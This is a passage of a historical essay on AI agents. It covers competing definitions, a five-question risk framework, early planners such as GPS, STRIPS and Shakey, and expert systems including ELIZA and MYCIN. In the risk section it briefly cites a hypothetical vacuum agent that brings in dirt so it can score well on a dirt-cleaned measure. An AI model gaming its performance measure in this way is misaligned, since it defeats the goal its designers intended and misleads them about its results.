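# AI agents from symbolic planners to language models: how the idea and its risks changed

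## What an agent is and how its risks can be compared

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them, in pursuit of some goal. Researchers have built such systems since the 1950s, and the word now covers theorem provers, medical advisers, walking robots, shopping programs, Go players and language models that operate a computer. These systems work and fail in very different ways, but they share a loop in which the agent observes, chooses an action, carries it out, and then observes a world that the action may have changed.

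*Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides by Russell, Norvig and Roli, describes a simple agent, a robot vacuum cleaner whose world is two squares of floor, A and B. At each step, its sensors report which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. Its environment is everything outside it that its actions can affect and its inputs report on, here the floor and the dirt. Its goal is a clean floor. Its policy is the rule, written or learned, that determines which action it takes in each situation. Three instructions are enough for this robot: suck if the square is dirty, move right if A is clean, and move left if B is clean.

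In mathematical terms, the policy is a function f : P* → A, where P* is the set of all possible sequences of observations and A is the set of actions. The function takes the whole sequence because the right action can depend on something the agent saw earlier and no longer sees. In principle, one could write any policy as a table with an action for every possible sequence, but in practice the table would be far too large. Russell and Norvig (1995) estimate in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the textbook behind those slides, that an agent that only plays chess would need a table of about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. Much of the history of agents concerns what researchers used instead of that table, whether a search procedure, a set of rules or a trained network.

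The vacuum's three lines don't include the goal of a clean floor. Russell and Norvig noted that a goal need not exist inside the agent and can instead be the standard by which people judge its design.

### Where the word came from

The usual account of where the idea of an agent came from is the computer scientist Alan Kay's. In *Scientific American* in 1984, he credited the idea to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, and the term to Oliver Selfridge, McCarthy's colleague at MIT. They had in mind a program that could take a goal from a person, work out the details, and ask for advice when it got stuck. The Tech's obituary *Oliver G. Selfridge ’45* (2008) also credits Selfridge with coining "intelligent agents", though it may be repeating Kay.

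The written record only partly fits this story. *The Etymology of "Agent" and "Proxy" in Computer Networking Discourse* (Reagle, 1998) traces the first apparent use in AI to two documents from 1959: a report on simulating behaviour by B. and S. Rome, and Selfridge's own paper on Pandemonium, a pattern-recognition scheme. The date and the name fit Kay's account, but the meaning does not, because these "agents" or "demons" were small components that together produced some larger behaviour, not assistants given a goal by a user. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) dates the first indexed publication to use the term to 1973. Reagle's sources are fourteen years older, so the 1973 date probably reflects what the indexes cover more than when people began using the word.

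By the time Kay wrote, the idea had spread beyond research labs. Steve Jobs told an interviewer in 1984 that computers were still tools and would next become "agents" that anticipate what a person wants. He expected this to mature by the early 1990s.

### Three definitions

Research on agents surged in the early 1990s, and researchers disagreed about what an agent was. In *Intelligent Agents*, a survey that researchers still cite, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeated a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt that the question "what is an agent?" is as embarrassing for people who build agents as "what is intelligence?" is for the rest of AI. They responded by separating a weak notion of an agent from a strong one.

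Under the weak notion, an agent is a computer system, usually software, with four properties:

- Autonomy: it operates "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of agent-communication language.
- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds to changes there "in a timely fashion".
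- Pro-activeness: beyond responding, it shows "goal-directed behaviour by taking the initiative".

The strong notion keeps all four and also requires the builders to conceive of the system, or implement it, in terms that people normally apply to one another, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation.

Russell and Norvig's definition requires much less. They define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on it through effectors, which are whatever the system acts with, such as hands, motors or characters on a screen.

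Franklin and Graesser (1996) found that too loose in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*. They argued that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, then every program is an agent. They wanted a definition that would exclude a payroll program, so they required an autonomous agent to be part of an environment that it both senses and changes. It must act "over time, in pursuit of its own agenda", and its actions must affect what it senses later. The payroll program fails because the cheques it prints do not normally change what it reads next, and because it runs once and then stops until somebody calls it again.

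### Four test cases

The definitions give different results when applied to four familiar systems. Some of the results below appear in the sources, and others follow from the wording of the definitions.

| System | Russell and Norvig | Franklin and Graesser | Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Agent | Agent | Not an agent: no initiative, no communication |
| Chess program | Agent | Agent if it plays a whole game; not if it returns one move and stops | Doubtful: it pursues a goal, but communicates only if moves count as messages |
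| Chatbot that only answers | Agent | Doubtful: its replies shape the next question, but its "own agenda" is hard to find | Not an agent: it never takes the initiative |
| Program that books travel | Agent | Agent, provided it keeps running | Agent, if it starts work unprompted and deals with other systems |

The thermostat has been the most troublesome case for definitions of an agent. Franklin and Graesser count it as one, though they remark that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes". Thirty years later, researchers still disagree. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025), which argues more broadly that "agentic AI" is a new name for old ideas, uses a thermostat to illustrate the cycle of perceiving, thinking and acting. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) excludes it, arguing that a thermostat only compares the temperature with a setpoint and cannot appraise whether a change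 is significant.

Wooldridge and Jennings quote the AI researcher Yoav Shoham, who says a light switch can be coherently described as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. But Shoham argues that this description "does not buy us anything", since we already have a simpler mechanical one. Wooldridge and Jennings conclude that an agent, in the strong sense, is a system whose simplest consistent description needs beliefs and desires. Oddly, this definition makes whether something is an agent depend partly on how well people understand it.

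The same chess code can count as an agent or not, depending on how it is used. A program that plays a whole game senses positions that its own earlier moves helped to create, so it meets Franklin and Graesser's conditions. Without that loop, when a person types in one position and reads off one move, it looks like the payroll program. Franklin and Graesser make the same point about spell checkers. One that the writer calls up is typically not an agent, but one that monitors the typing and corrects it on the fly might well be.

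Whether a chatbot counts as an agent is more disputed today than it was in 1995. Russell and Norvig included an interactive English tutor in their list of agents, with typed words as its percepts and printed exercises and suggestions as its actions. They anticipated and rejected the objection that a keyboard and a screen are not a "real" environment. Bent excludes basic chatbots and requires an agent to change its environment in a lasting way, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep track of the state of things between interactions. Vendors apply the label more broadly. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found it used for systems ranging from single-step ones that answer one prompt to customer-support systems that work through many steps.

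In 1995, Wooldridge and Jennings imagined a travel assistant that is easy to recognize as an agent. It detects an email accepting its user's conference paper, consults databases without being asked, and presents the cheapest ways to get to the conference.

The disagreement is mostly over whether a system's actions affect what it observes next and whether it ever starts anything itself. It would not have bothered Russell and Norvig, who called the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". Recent frameworks that Bent reviews also treat agency as a matter of degree. Even so, practitioners may be settling on a usage. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, reported using the word in conversation without feeling the need to define it, a month after Bent had called it diluted beyond utility.

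### Five questions about risk

Knowing whether a system counts as an agent doesn't help much in judging how dangerous it is. Russell and Norvig's list also includes a refinery controller, which reads temperatures and pressures and opens and closes valves. It runs the same basic loop as a thermostat, but its mistakes can be more dangerous because it controls a refinery. The travel assistant of 1995 only showed its user some options. A version that also pays for the ticket is no more clearly an agent, but it can do much more harm.

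Five questions are more useful here because they apply to any agent, however it works. The questions are who wrote the agent's goal, where its knowledge came from, what it can affect, whether people can read its reasons, and how far an error spreads.

The goal someone chooses for an agent can be wrong even when the machine works perfectly. Russell and Norvig give the example of a vacuum cleaner judged by the amount of dirt it cleans up. They warn that a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and score well. Better sensors or faster motors would only make the result worse, because the mistake is in the measure. Selfridge hoped for an agent that could avoid this problem by learning its user's purposes. In a talk that Find Grave's *Oliver Gordon Selfridge* quotes, he wanted it to "do as I want rather than the silly things I might say". The goal would then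 depend partly on the agent's guess about what the person wants, which brings its own risks.

An agent's knowledge can come from its designers or from its own experience. Russell and Norvig use "autonomy" for the extent to which experience determines behaviour, while Wooldridge and Jennings use it for operating without direct human intervention. A thermostat that runs all winter without human help but learns nothing is autonomous only in the second sense. Built-in knowledge fails when its assumptions are wrong. In Russell and Norvig's example, a dung beetle carries a ball of dung to plug its nest, and if someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Designers can at least try to list such assumptions beforehand. An agent that learns may cope with the missing ball, but its designers will find it harder to foresee what else it will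 learn.

What an agent can affect depends on the effectors or software that people connect to it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which still starts from Russell and Norvig's definition, gives fetching information from a website and clicking a button for the user as typical actions of a current agent. Fetching information is usually harmless, but the effect of a click depends on what the button does. Mitchell and colleagues rank such systems by how much control the model has. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. Further up, the model picks which tool to run, and above that it decides whether to continue and which step to take next. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They argue that the risk to people rises as users give up more control.

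This is plausible, but it rests on a review of products, surveys, case studies and news reports, not on measurements of how often harm occurs at each level. Risk also depends on what an agent can reach, not only on how much control it has. A householder gives a thermostat nearly all control over the heating for months at a time, but little can go wrong because the thermostat can only operate the heater.

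Agents also differ in whether people can read their reasons. A rule such as "if the car in front is braking, start braking" explains the action it produces, and anyone who dislikes the action can find the rule and change it. Access to the mechanism does not always provide such a usable explanation. Wooldridge and Jennings observe that even with a complete technical description of a computer, nobody would use it to explain why a menu appears when someone clicks an icon. People talk about beliefs and wants instead. Such explanations can predict behaviour well, but they are weak evidence about what produced it, and people rely on them more when they understand the mechanism less.

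How far an error spreads depends first on the task. Russell and Norvig call an environment episodic when the quality of each action depends on that episode alone. A robot that sorts parts on a conveyor belt can misjudge one part without affecting the next, whereas a taxi driver's wrong turn affects the rest of the trip. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same difference in language-model systems, where an inaccuracy in a single tool call may lead to the wrong tool, while errors over many steps compound. The agent's distance from its user also matters. Franklin and Graesser noted in 1996 that mobile agents, programs that move from one machine to another across a network, "may be beyond calling back by the user". The number of copies matters too, because a faulty rule installed in a million thermostats can cause a million faults at the same time.

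### The kinds of agent, with dates

Most of the kinds of agent below are still in use, so they overlap rather than form a series of eras, and their starting dates are approximate. Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, found that a timeline did not work even for their part of the subject, where several lines of research ran in parallel and all remain active.

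- Planners, from 1956, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems.
- Reward learners, also from the 1950s, with programs that improved at checkers; their best-known successes, in Atari games and Go, came in the 2010s.
- Utility maximisers, with mathematics from the 1940s and 1950s and wide use in AI from the late 1980s.
- Rule-based experts, from the mid-1960s, with a commercial peak in the 1980s.
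- Reactive robots, from the mid-1980s.
- Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions, from the late 1980s.
- Software assistants and societies of cooperating programs, mostly from the 1990s.
- Language-model agents, from about 2022.

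## Programs that plan toward a goal

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state to a goal. The Logic Theorist is a planner if rewriting a formula counts as an action, but it only worked on logic. Its creators, working with the programmer J. C. Shaw, then wanted a method that didn't depend on the subject. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) presented the result, the General Problem Solver (GPS).

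### Working on the difference

GPS needs a person to describe a problem in terms of objects, such as formulas or arrangements of things, and operators, which turn one object into another. The person also lists the kinds of difference between objects that matter, and supplies a table linking each kind to the operators that can change it. GPS then works with three types of goal:

- Transform object A into object B. GPS compares the two. If they differ, it sets itself the goal of reducing the difference, and then tries to transform the new object into B.
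- Reduce a difference between A and B. GPS looks up the difference in the table and sets itself the goal of applying one of the operators it finds there.
- Apply an operator to A. If A has the form the operator requires, GPS applies it. If not, the mismatch is one more difference to reduce.

Newell and Simon illustrated what they called means-ends analysis with a parent who has to get a child to nursery school. The difference between the current situation and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car won't start without a new battery, and nobody at the garage that has batteries knows the parent needs one, so the next problem is how to contact the garage.

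In one published run, GPS had to turn R ∧ (¬P → Q) into (Q ∨ P) ∧ R, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". It first found that R was on the wrong side. Its table linked a difference in position to a rule for swapping the two halves of a formula, so GPS applied that rule and got (¬P → Q) ∧ R.

The left half still had an arrow where the target had an "or". The first rule that GPS tried converts between "or" and "and", so it applies only to a formula that contains one of them. GPS rejected the subgoal of removing the arrow first, because that would have been no easier than its current goal, and backed up. The next rule turned "if not P then Q" into "P or Q", and another swap produced the target.

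In a less successful run, GPS started with (R → ¬P) ∧ (¬R → Q) and had to reach ¬(¬Q ∧ P), which doesn't contain R. To get rid of R, it tried keeping only the first half of the formula, then only the second, but gave up on both because the first half has no Q and the second has no P. Newell and Simon also intended GPS as a theory of how people think, so they were happy to publish such dead ends, and they compared the program's trace with what a student said while solving the same problem aloud.

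GPS was general in that its method contained nothing about logic. But a person still had to decide which differences mattered and fill in the table, and that work was a good part of solving the problem.

### Deducing what to do

In *Programs with Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1958) proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would move more of the problem-solving knowledge out of its code and into statements that people could add to. People could improve its behaviour "merely by making statements to it", even if they knew little or nothing about how it worked inside. He thought that before a program could learn something, it had to be "capable of being told it".

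McCarthy's example is a trip to the airport. The traveller is at a desk, the desk and the car are at home, and the home and the airport are in the same county. He writes these facts as at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home) and so on, and adds that "at" is transitive, so someone at a desk at home is at home. The home is walkable and the county is drivable. One rule allows walking between two places in a walkable area. Another allows driving between two places in a drivable area if the car is at the starting point and the traveller is at the car. The program's goal is want(at(I, airport)).

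From these the Advice Taker would deduce that the traveller can walk from the desk to the car, which brings about at(I, car), and that, once at the car, the traveller can drive to the airport, which brings about at(I, airport). Another rule chains the two actions into a program of walking and then driving. Under the last premise, if a situation holds and a program of actions starting from it would achieve something wanted, the machine should do the first action. It would therefore deduce do(go(desk, car, walking)), and deducing this makes it act. The routine would then run again.

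None of this ran on a computer at the time. McCarthy listed sixteen premises but admitted that he could not fully explain how the program would find them among all its stored facts. He said it should never run its deduction routine on all those facts at once, because this would take too long. He tentatively proposed filing facts under the goals they served, so that the rules about walking and driving would be listed under "want to be somewhere".

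The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who heard the talk, objected that "walk to your car" did not seriously follow from the premises. A taxi might be cheaper, or the traveller might prefer to cancel the flight. The conclusion does follow formally, but only because, under the last premise, the machine carries out any program that achieves the goal, without comparing it with alternatives or considering its other effects. Bar-Hillel's objection is best read as an objection to that premise.

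### A plan, state by state

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) combined the two approaches in their problem solver, STRIPS. It describes the world in statements of formal logic, as the Advice Taker does, and chooses actions based on the difference between the present state and the goal, as GPS does.

A STRIPS operator is a description of an action in three parts. Its preconditions are the statements that must be true before the action. Its delete list contains the statements that the action may make false, and its add list contains those that it makes true. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, a collection of SRI's reports on the robot that used STRIPS, includes an example with two operators:

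| Operator | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through door d from room x to room y | Robot in x; d connects x and y | Robot's old room | Robot in y |
| Push box b through door d from room x to room y | Robot in x; b in x; d connects x and y | Robot's old room; b's old room | Robot in y; b in y |

The robot starts in room R1, a box is in room R2, and door D1 connects the rooms. The goal is for some box to be in R1.

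STRIPS begins by trying to prove that the goal is already true, and fails. It then looks for an operator whose add list would let the proof go through, and finds the push, which could put the box in R1. The push requires the robot to be in R2 with the box. That is false, so it becomes a subgoal, and going through D1 would achieve it. The preconditions for going through the door are already true, so STRIPS can stop working backwards and apply the operators in order:

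| State | Robot | Box | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | R1 | R2 | Go through D1 into R2 |
| Second | R2 | R2 | Push the box through D1 into R1 |
| Final | R1 | R1 | None: the goal is true |

All this happens in the model. The robot hasn't moved yet.

A plan can be correct according to a program's model and still fail in the real world if the model leaves something out. In *STRIPS*, a design note, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) worked through a problem by hand before the program was finished. A robot has to move object B from place b to place k, and get object C away from place c. The plan they derive is to go to c, push C to b, and then push B from b to k. Pushing C to b is convenient because it brings the robot to B, but B is still at b when C arrives. The model has a rule that one object can't be in two places, but no rule that two objects can't be in the same place. Unless b had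 room for both, a real robot following the plan would have run C into B.

### Shakey and its rooms

Shakey was a robot cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, a range finder and touch-sensitive whiskers. A large computer controlled it by radio. SRI worked on it from 1966 to 1972 and named it Shakey because the camera shook when it moved. SRI's *Shakey the Robot* calls it the first mobile robot able to perceive and reason about its surroundings. It could take a typed English command, convert it into logic, plan, find a route around obstacles, and push boxes from room to room.

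It managed this in a building that its makers had carefully prepared. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), a retrospective that includes recollections by project members, describes half a dozen rooms containing large geometric blocks. The SRI reports add that the blocks were plain boxes and wedges painted a uniform red, grey or white. Black would have given the camera better contrast, but it didn't reflect enough light for the range finder. The team chose floor tiles without visible markings and ran a dark moulding along the bottom of the walls so that the camera could see where the floor ended. Even so, when the team first ran a program to check for a clear path, the program picked up the texture of the tiles at steep camera angles and gave false alarms.

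Shakey was also slow. Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, wrote that "on a very good day" it could make and carry out a plan over a period of hours. Edward Feigenbaum, a contributor to the retrospective, doubts that it travelled a kilometre in total. *Life* magazine nevertheless called it the "first electronic person" in 1970.

Shakey's most impressive ability may have been how it responded when a plan went wrong. Nilsson reprints the team's description of one experiment, written before they carried it out and filmed it. The team told Shakey to use a certain box to block a door in a room with a clock on the wall. Shakey's plan took it through a "mystery room", whose contents it didn't know, and then through a door into the clock room. While Shakey was on its way, the experimenters put an extra box in front of that door.

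Shakey took a picture, found the path blocked, measured the obstacle, named it BOX3 and added it to the model. It also assumed, "perhaps optimistically" in the report's words, that BOX3 was pushable. STRIPS had stored the plan in a general form, with variables in place of particular rooms and doors, so Shakey didn't have to plan again from the beginning. PLANEX, the program that supervised the execution of plans, found that the same plan would work with a different room in the middle. Shakey went through the computer room, entered the clock room by another door, and pushed the box into place against the door it had just used.

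Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, explain how PLANEX supervised the execution of a plan. For each step, the system computed the set of statements that had to be true for the rest of the plan to succeed. After every action, PLANEX checked whether the goal was already true, then checked the conditions for each step, working backwards from the last. It carried out the first step whose conditions were met, so it could skip steps that happened to be unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed. It sent the problem back to STRIPS only when no step was usable.

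PLANEX checked only the conditions that the rest of the plan needed. If a step left the robot facing north and no later step relied on that, PLANEX did not check the direction. But it treated sensor readings as correct. It made no allowance for camera errors that could make a true statement look false, and it couldn't call for another look when a reading was uncertain. Other programs handled part of this problem by keeping a running estimate of the error in Shakey's position. When the estimate grew too large, Shakey took a picture of a landmark such as a doorjamb and corrected its estimated location.

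### What stays the same, what can go wrong, and where to look

Planners of this kind ran into difficulties that better cameras wouldn't have removed. One concerns everything that an action does not change. A person takes it for granted that crossing a room leaves the furniture where it was, but this doesn't follow in logic unless a statement makes it follow. Before STRIPS, Cordell Green at SRI had built a system that treated planning purely as theorem proving. Nilsson and Fikes point out that it needed special axioms such as this one:

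OBJECT(u, s) ∧ AT(u, x, s) → AT(u, x, goto(y, z, s))

In words, if object u is at place x in situation s, it is still at x after the robot goes from y to z. The system needed another such axiom for pushing, and more for the doors, the lights and the colours of the blocks. The difficulty of keeping track of what actions leave unchanged is called the frame problem. A world with 20 actions and 100 changeable facts could need close to 2,000 such axioms, and the system might also have to prove, after each move in a long plan, that a box was still where it had been.

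STRIPS assumes that an action changes only what its delete and add lists mention. This saves a great deal of work, but whoever writes the lists must account for every side effect. Suppose the model contains the statement that box 1 is next to box 2, which the system worked out from their positions. If the robot pushes box 1 away and the delete list mentions only its position, the statement that the boxes are next to each other stays in the model. Nilsson and Fikes dealt with this by attaching to each derived statement the basic statements it depended on, so that the system could discard the derived statement when any of those basic statements was removed.

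They had no similar remedy for changes the robot didn't cause. In STRIPS's model, only the planned actions changed the world, one at a time. If a colleague moved a box in another room, the model was wrong until Shakey looked again. Fikes and Nilsson later called their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed" and wrote that it took many years for anyone to make the idea precise.

The qualification problem, as McCarthy later named it, concerns what must be true before an action rather than what stays true after it. In the airport example, the traveller can drive if the car is at the starting point, the traveller is at the car, and both ends of the journey are in a drivable county. The rule leaves out a flat battery, lost keys, a flooded road or, in an example McCarthy liked, a potato in the tailpipe. However many such conditions are added, someone will think of another. Even a complete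 list would help little, because checking every item would take the traveller too long to catch the flight.

PLANEX is a practical way to cope with this problem. The planner assumes that the usual conditions are enough, and the supervisor checks after each step whether the plan is going as expected. This works for failures that can be noticed and repaired, such as a box blocking a door, but not when the first failure does lasting damage.

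Even with a perfect model, a planner still has to find a plan. If 10 actions are possible at each step, there are a million sequences of 6 steps and a trillion of 12. A computer that checked a thousand sequences per second would need about 17 minutes to check all the 6-step sequences and about 32 years to check all the 12-step ones. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. Faster hardware helps little, because a machine a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead in the same time.

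Nilsson and Fikes at SRI rejected the simplest design, which tries every applicable operator in every state, because it would produce "an undesirably large tree". The table in GPS and the add lists in STRIPS let the programs skip most of that tree, and so did saved plans. When Shakey had to unblock the door that BOX3 was obstructing, STRIPS reused the first four steps of its earlier plan as if they were a single action.

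Peter Hart, Nilsson and Bertram Raphael developed a better algorithm for finding routes, called A*. It ranks each point n by f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g is the distance traveled to reach n and h is an estimate of the distance from n to the goal, and it continues from the point with the lowest total. As long as h never overestimates, the route it finds is the shortest. But A* needs a good estimate, which is easy to get for distances on a floor plan and much harder to get for an arbitrary goal stated in logic.

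### The Lighthill report

The combinatorial explosion soon led to a dispute about whether the research deserved funding. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI, and published his report in 1973 with several replies.

Lighthill divided the field into three areas. He saw value in advanced automation, meaning machines for specific practical jobs, and in using computers to study the brain. He was much less impressed by the third area, which was supposed to connect the other two and consisted largely of building robots. He thought its results had fallen far short of its promises, and he blamed the combinatorial explosion in particular. General methods that did well on small problems broke down as the amount of knowledge grew, and programs that performed well, such as those for chess, owed much of their success to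 knowledge people had put into them.

The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that the middle area was basic research with its own aims and didn't need to justify itself as a bridge. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on AI at Edinburgh, thought the subject was justified mainly by what it could reveal about human thought. McCarthy debated Lighthill on British television that year, alongside Donald Michie and Richard Gregory. In a review, he argued that the three areas left out the field's main business, which was to study how problem solving works, whether a brain or a factory machine does it. He also conceded that AI research had serious deficiencies, though not the ones Lighthill had found.

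Lighthill was largely right about the combinatorial explosion in the programs of the time. General search did not scale up, and the next successes came from programs with extensive specialised human knowledge. His low opinion of the robot work looks less justified in hindsight. Kuipers and colleagues report that most modern planners use STRIPS rules or something derived from them. They also report that a planner built on such rules scheduled production at an Australian brewery, and that a descendant of A* plans routes for the Curiosity rover on Mars. Nilsson, who compiled this list, helped invent both STRIPS and A*, but the uses are real.

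People often blame the report for the cuts in British AI funding that followed. It can't have ended the Shakey project, which had stopped in 1972. According to Feigenbaum, the American defence agency that funded Shakey had moved its money from robotics to speech understanding and to programs built around expert knowledge. Planning research continued without the robot. In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks attacked the whole idea of acting from an internal model. Planning research still supplied part of the Remote Agent software that controlled a spacecraft in the 1990s.

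### How a planner goes wrong

The goals of these programs are unusually easy to identify. A person typed the goal, and the program stored it as a formula that anyone who knew the notation could read. The plan was a list of named actions, and the model showed why each one was supposed to work. When the hand-worked plan pushes C onto B's spot, a reader can trace the mistake to one missing rule.

But a readable goal may still not be what the person wanted. In the box-fetching example, the formula requires only that some box be in R1, so STRIPS could fetch one that somebody was using to prop up a shelf. Nothing in STRIPS makes it avoid side effects that the goal doesn't mention. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had already warned in 1960 that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

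People also supplied nearly all the knowledge, as room layouts, operator descriptions and rules about objects. Shakey added the positions of things it saw and the plans it had saved. This was a limited kind of learning, and it could produce new mistakes. Nilsson's collection describes a stored plan for pushing two objects to two places. If STRIPS later filled in the same object for both, Shakey's model would put that object in two places at once. The team found the fault and added a condition to prevent it, which was possible because the stored plan was also readable.

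These programs posed little danger mostly because they could affect so little. GPS rewrote symbols, and the Advice Taker was only a proposal. Shakey could push boxes around a few rooms but had no arm, and by default it would not keep driving while one of its whiskers was touching something, although a program could override that reflex. These limits did not come from the planner. SRI had originally proposed the project to its military funders for reconnaissance, and Kuipers and colleagues recall a visiting general who asked, "Can you mount a 36-inch blade on that?" STRIPS would have planned for a robot with a blade in the same way, from the same kind of model.

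When the program failed, it usually ran out of time or found no plan, and Shakey stood still. It was worse when the program made a plan from a false model, such as one that relied on pushing a box that was actually fixed to the floor. Such an error could spoil every later step that depended on it, but the harm was limited because there was only one Shakey, it moved slowly, and the people who had written its model were usually in the building.

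## Programs that follow experts' rules

After general search failed to scale up, many researchers in the 1970s focused on giving programs detailed knowledge of one narrow subject. They built expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge, usually as production rules, and use it to do part of the specialist's job. A production rule has the form "if these conditions hold, draw this conclusion or take this action".

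McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes how such a program runs. It has a rule memory, a working memory that holds facts about the current case, and an interpreter that works in cycles. On each cycle, the interpreter compares the rules with working memory, selects one whose conditions all hold, and "fires" it by carrying out its action. A simplified rule might be "if the order includes a disk drive but no cable for it, add a cable". After this rule fires, its conditions no longer hold, but those of another rule, about where to run the cable, now might. If two rules match and one uses all the other's facts plus some extra ones, the interpreter picks the more specific rule.

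### ELIZA

The simplest famous program of this general kind is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s to hold typed conversations in English. Weizenbaum (1966) explains that the program looks for a keyword in what a person types, splits the sentence using a template attached to that keyword, and fits the pieces into a stock reply.

One ELIZA template is (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words. It splits "It seems that you hate me" into "it seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching reply rule is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), where 3 stands for the third piece, so ELIZA prints "What makes you think I hate you". The rule works the same way with other verbs, since the program stores nothing about what hating is. ELIZA also ranks keywords. "Everybody" outranks "I", so "I know everybody laughed at me" can produce "Who in particular are you thinking of".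 If ELIZA finds no keyword, it prints something like "Please go on" or returns to an earlier remark.

Weizenbaum's best-known script for ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. The user assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human, and that some wanted to be alone with it.

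Weizenbaum worried that people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output and had to judge how far to believe it. ELIZA showed "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding", and perhaps also the illusion of judgement worth trusting, and Weizenbaum saw "a certain danger" in that.

### How MYCIN reached a diagnosis

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and, later, meningitis. Doctors often have to start treatment before the laboratory has identified the organism, so MYCIN had to work with incomplete evidence.

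One of its rules reads, in slightly plainer English:

*If the organism is Gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is Bacteroides.*

MYCIN used such rules by backward chaining, which means starting from a question and working back to the facts that could answer it. To identify an organism, it collected every rule with a conclusion about identity. To test the rule above, it needed the result of the Gram stain, a dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups. It searched for rules that could supply that result and, if there were none, prompted the doctor for it. It then did the same for the organism's shape and need for oxygen. MYCIN kept trying the other rules it had collected even after one succeeded, because most rules gave only partial support to a conclusion and others might strengthen or weaken it.

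The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) that expresses how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. The support shrinks if the doctor is unsure of a condition. For example, if the least certain of the three conditions has a factor of 0.8, the rule contributes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, the combined factor is x + y(1 − x). The second rule adds a fraction y of the difference between x and 1. If the rule above contributes its full 0.6 and another contributes 0.5, the combined factor is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The order makes no difference, since 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 is also 0.8.

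The certainty-factor method was easy to use because a specialist could add a rule without recalculating the others, but it counted the same evidence twice if two rules relied on findings that usually occur together. According to the encyclopedia article *The Certainty-Factor Model*, it still became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems until Bayesian networks offered a sounder method.

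A doctor could also ask MYCIN why it needed a piece of information, and it would display the rule it was testing. This made its reasoning much easier to check than ELIZA's, but the program couldn't explain why the rule existed. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, later pointed out that a rule against giving tetracycline to young children didn't include the reason, which is that the drug discolours their growing teeth. Without that reason, a doctor couldn't tell from the program when an exception might be justified.

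### The blinded test

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose the cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

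Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. They didn't know who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist judged it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases missing a treatable organism |
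|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 (average 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN did well, but people sometimes overstate how well. It beat the best Stanford specialist by two ratings out of 80, and it tied with the treating doctors on the number of cases that most evaluators approved. Its advantage over those doctors came partly from prescribing fewer drugs. The doctors had prescribed two or three drugs in eight cases, and one drug or none would have been enough in six of them. The evaluators also disagreed with each other. In one case, four of them objected to MYCIN's choice of penicillin alone, while the other four had chosen the same treatment.

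The test also left out much of the medical work, because someone had already examined the patient, ordered tests and written the summary. In practice, a doctor would have had to type the answers into a terminal connected to a large shared computer, which could take half an hour.

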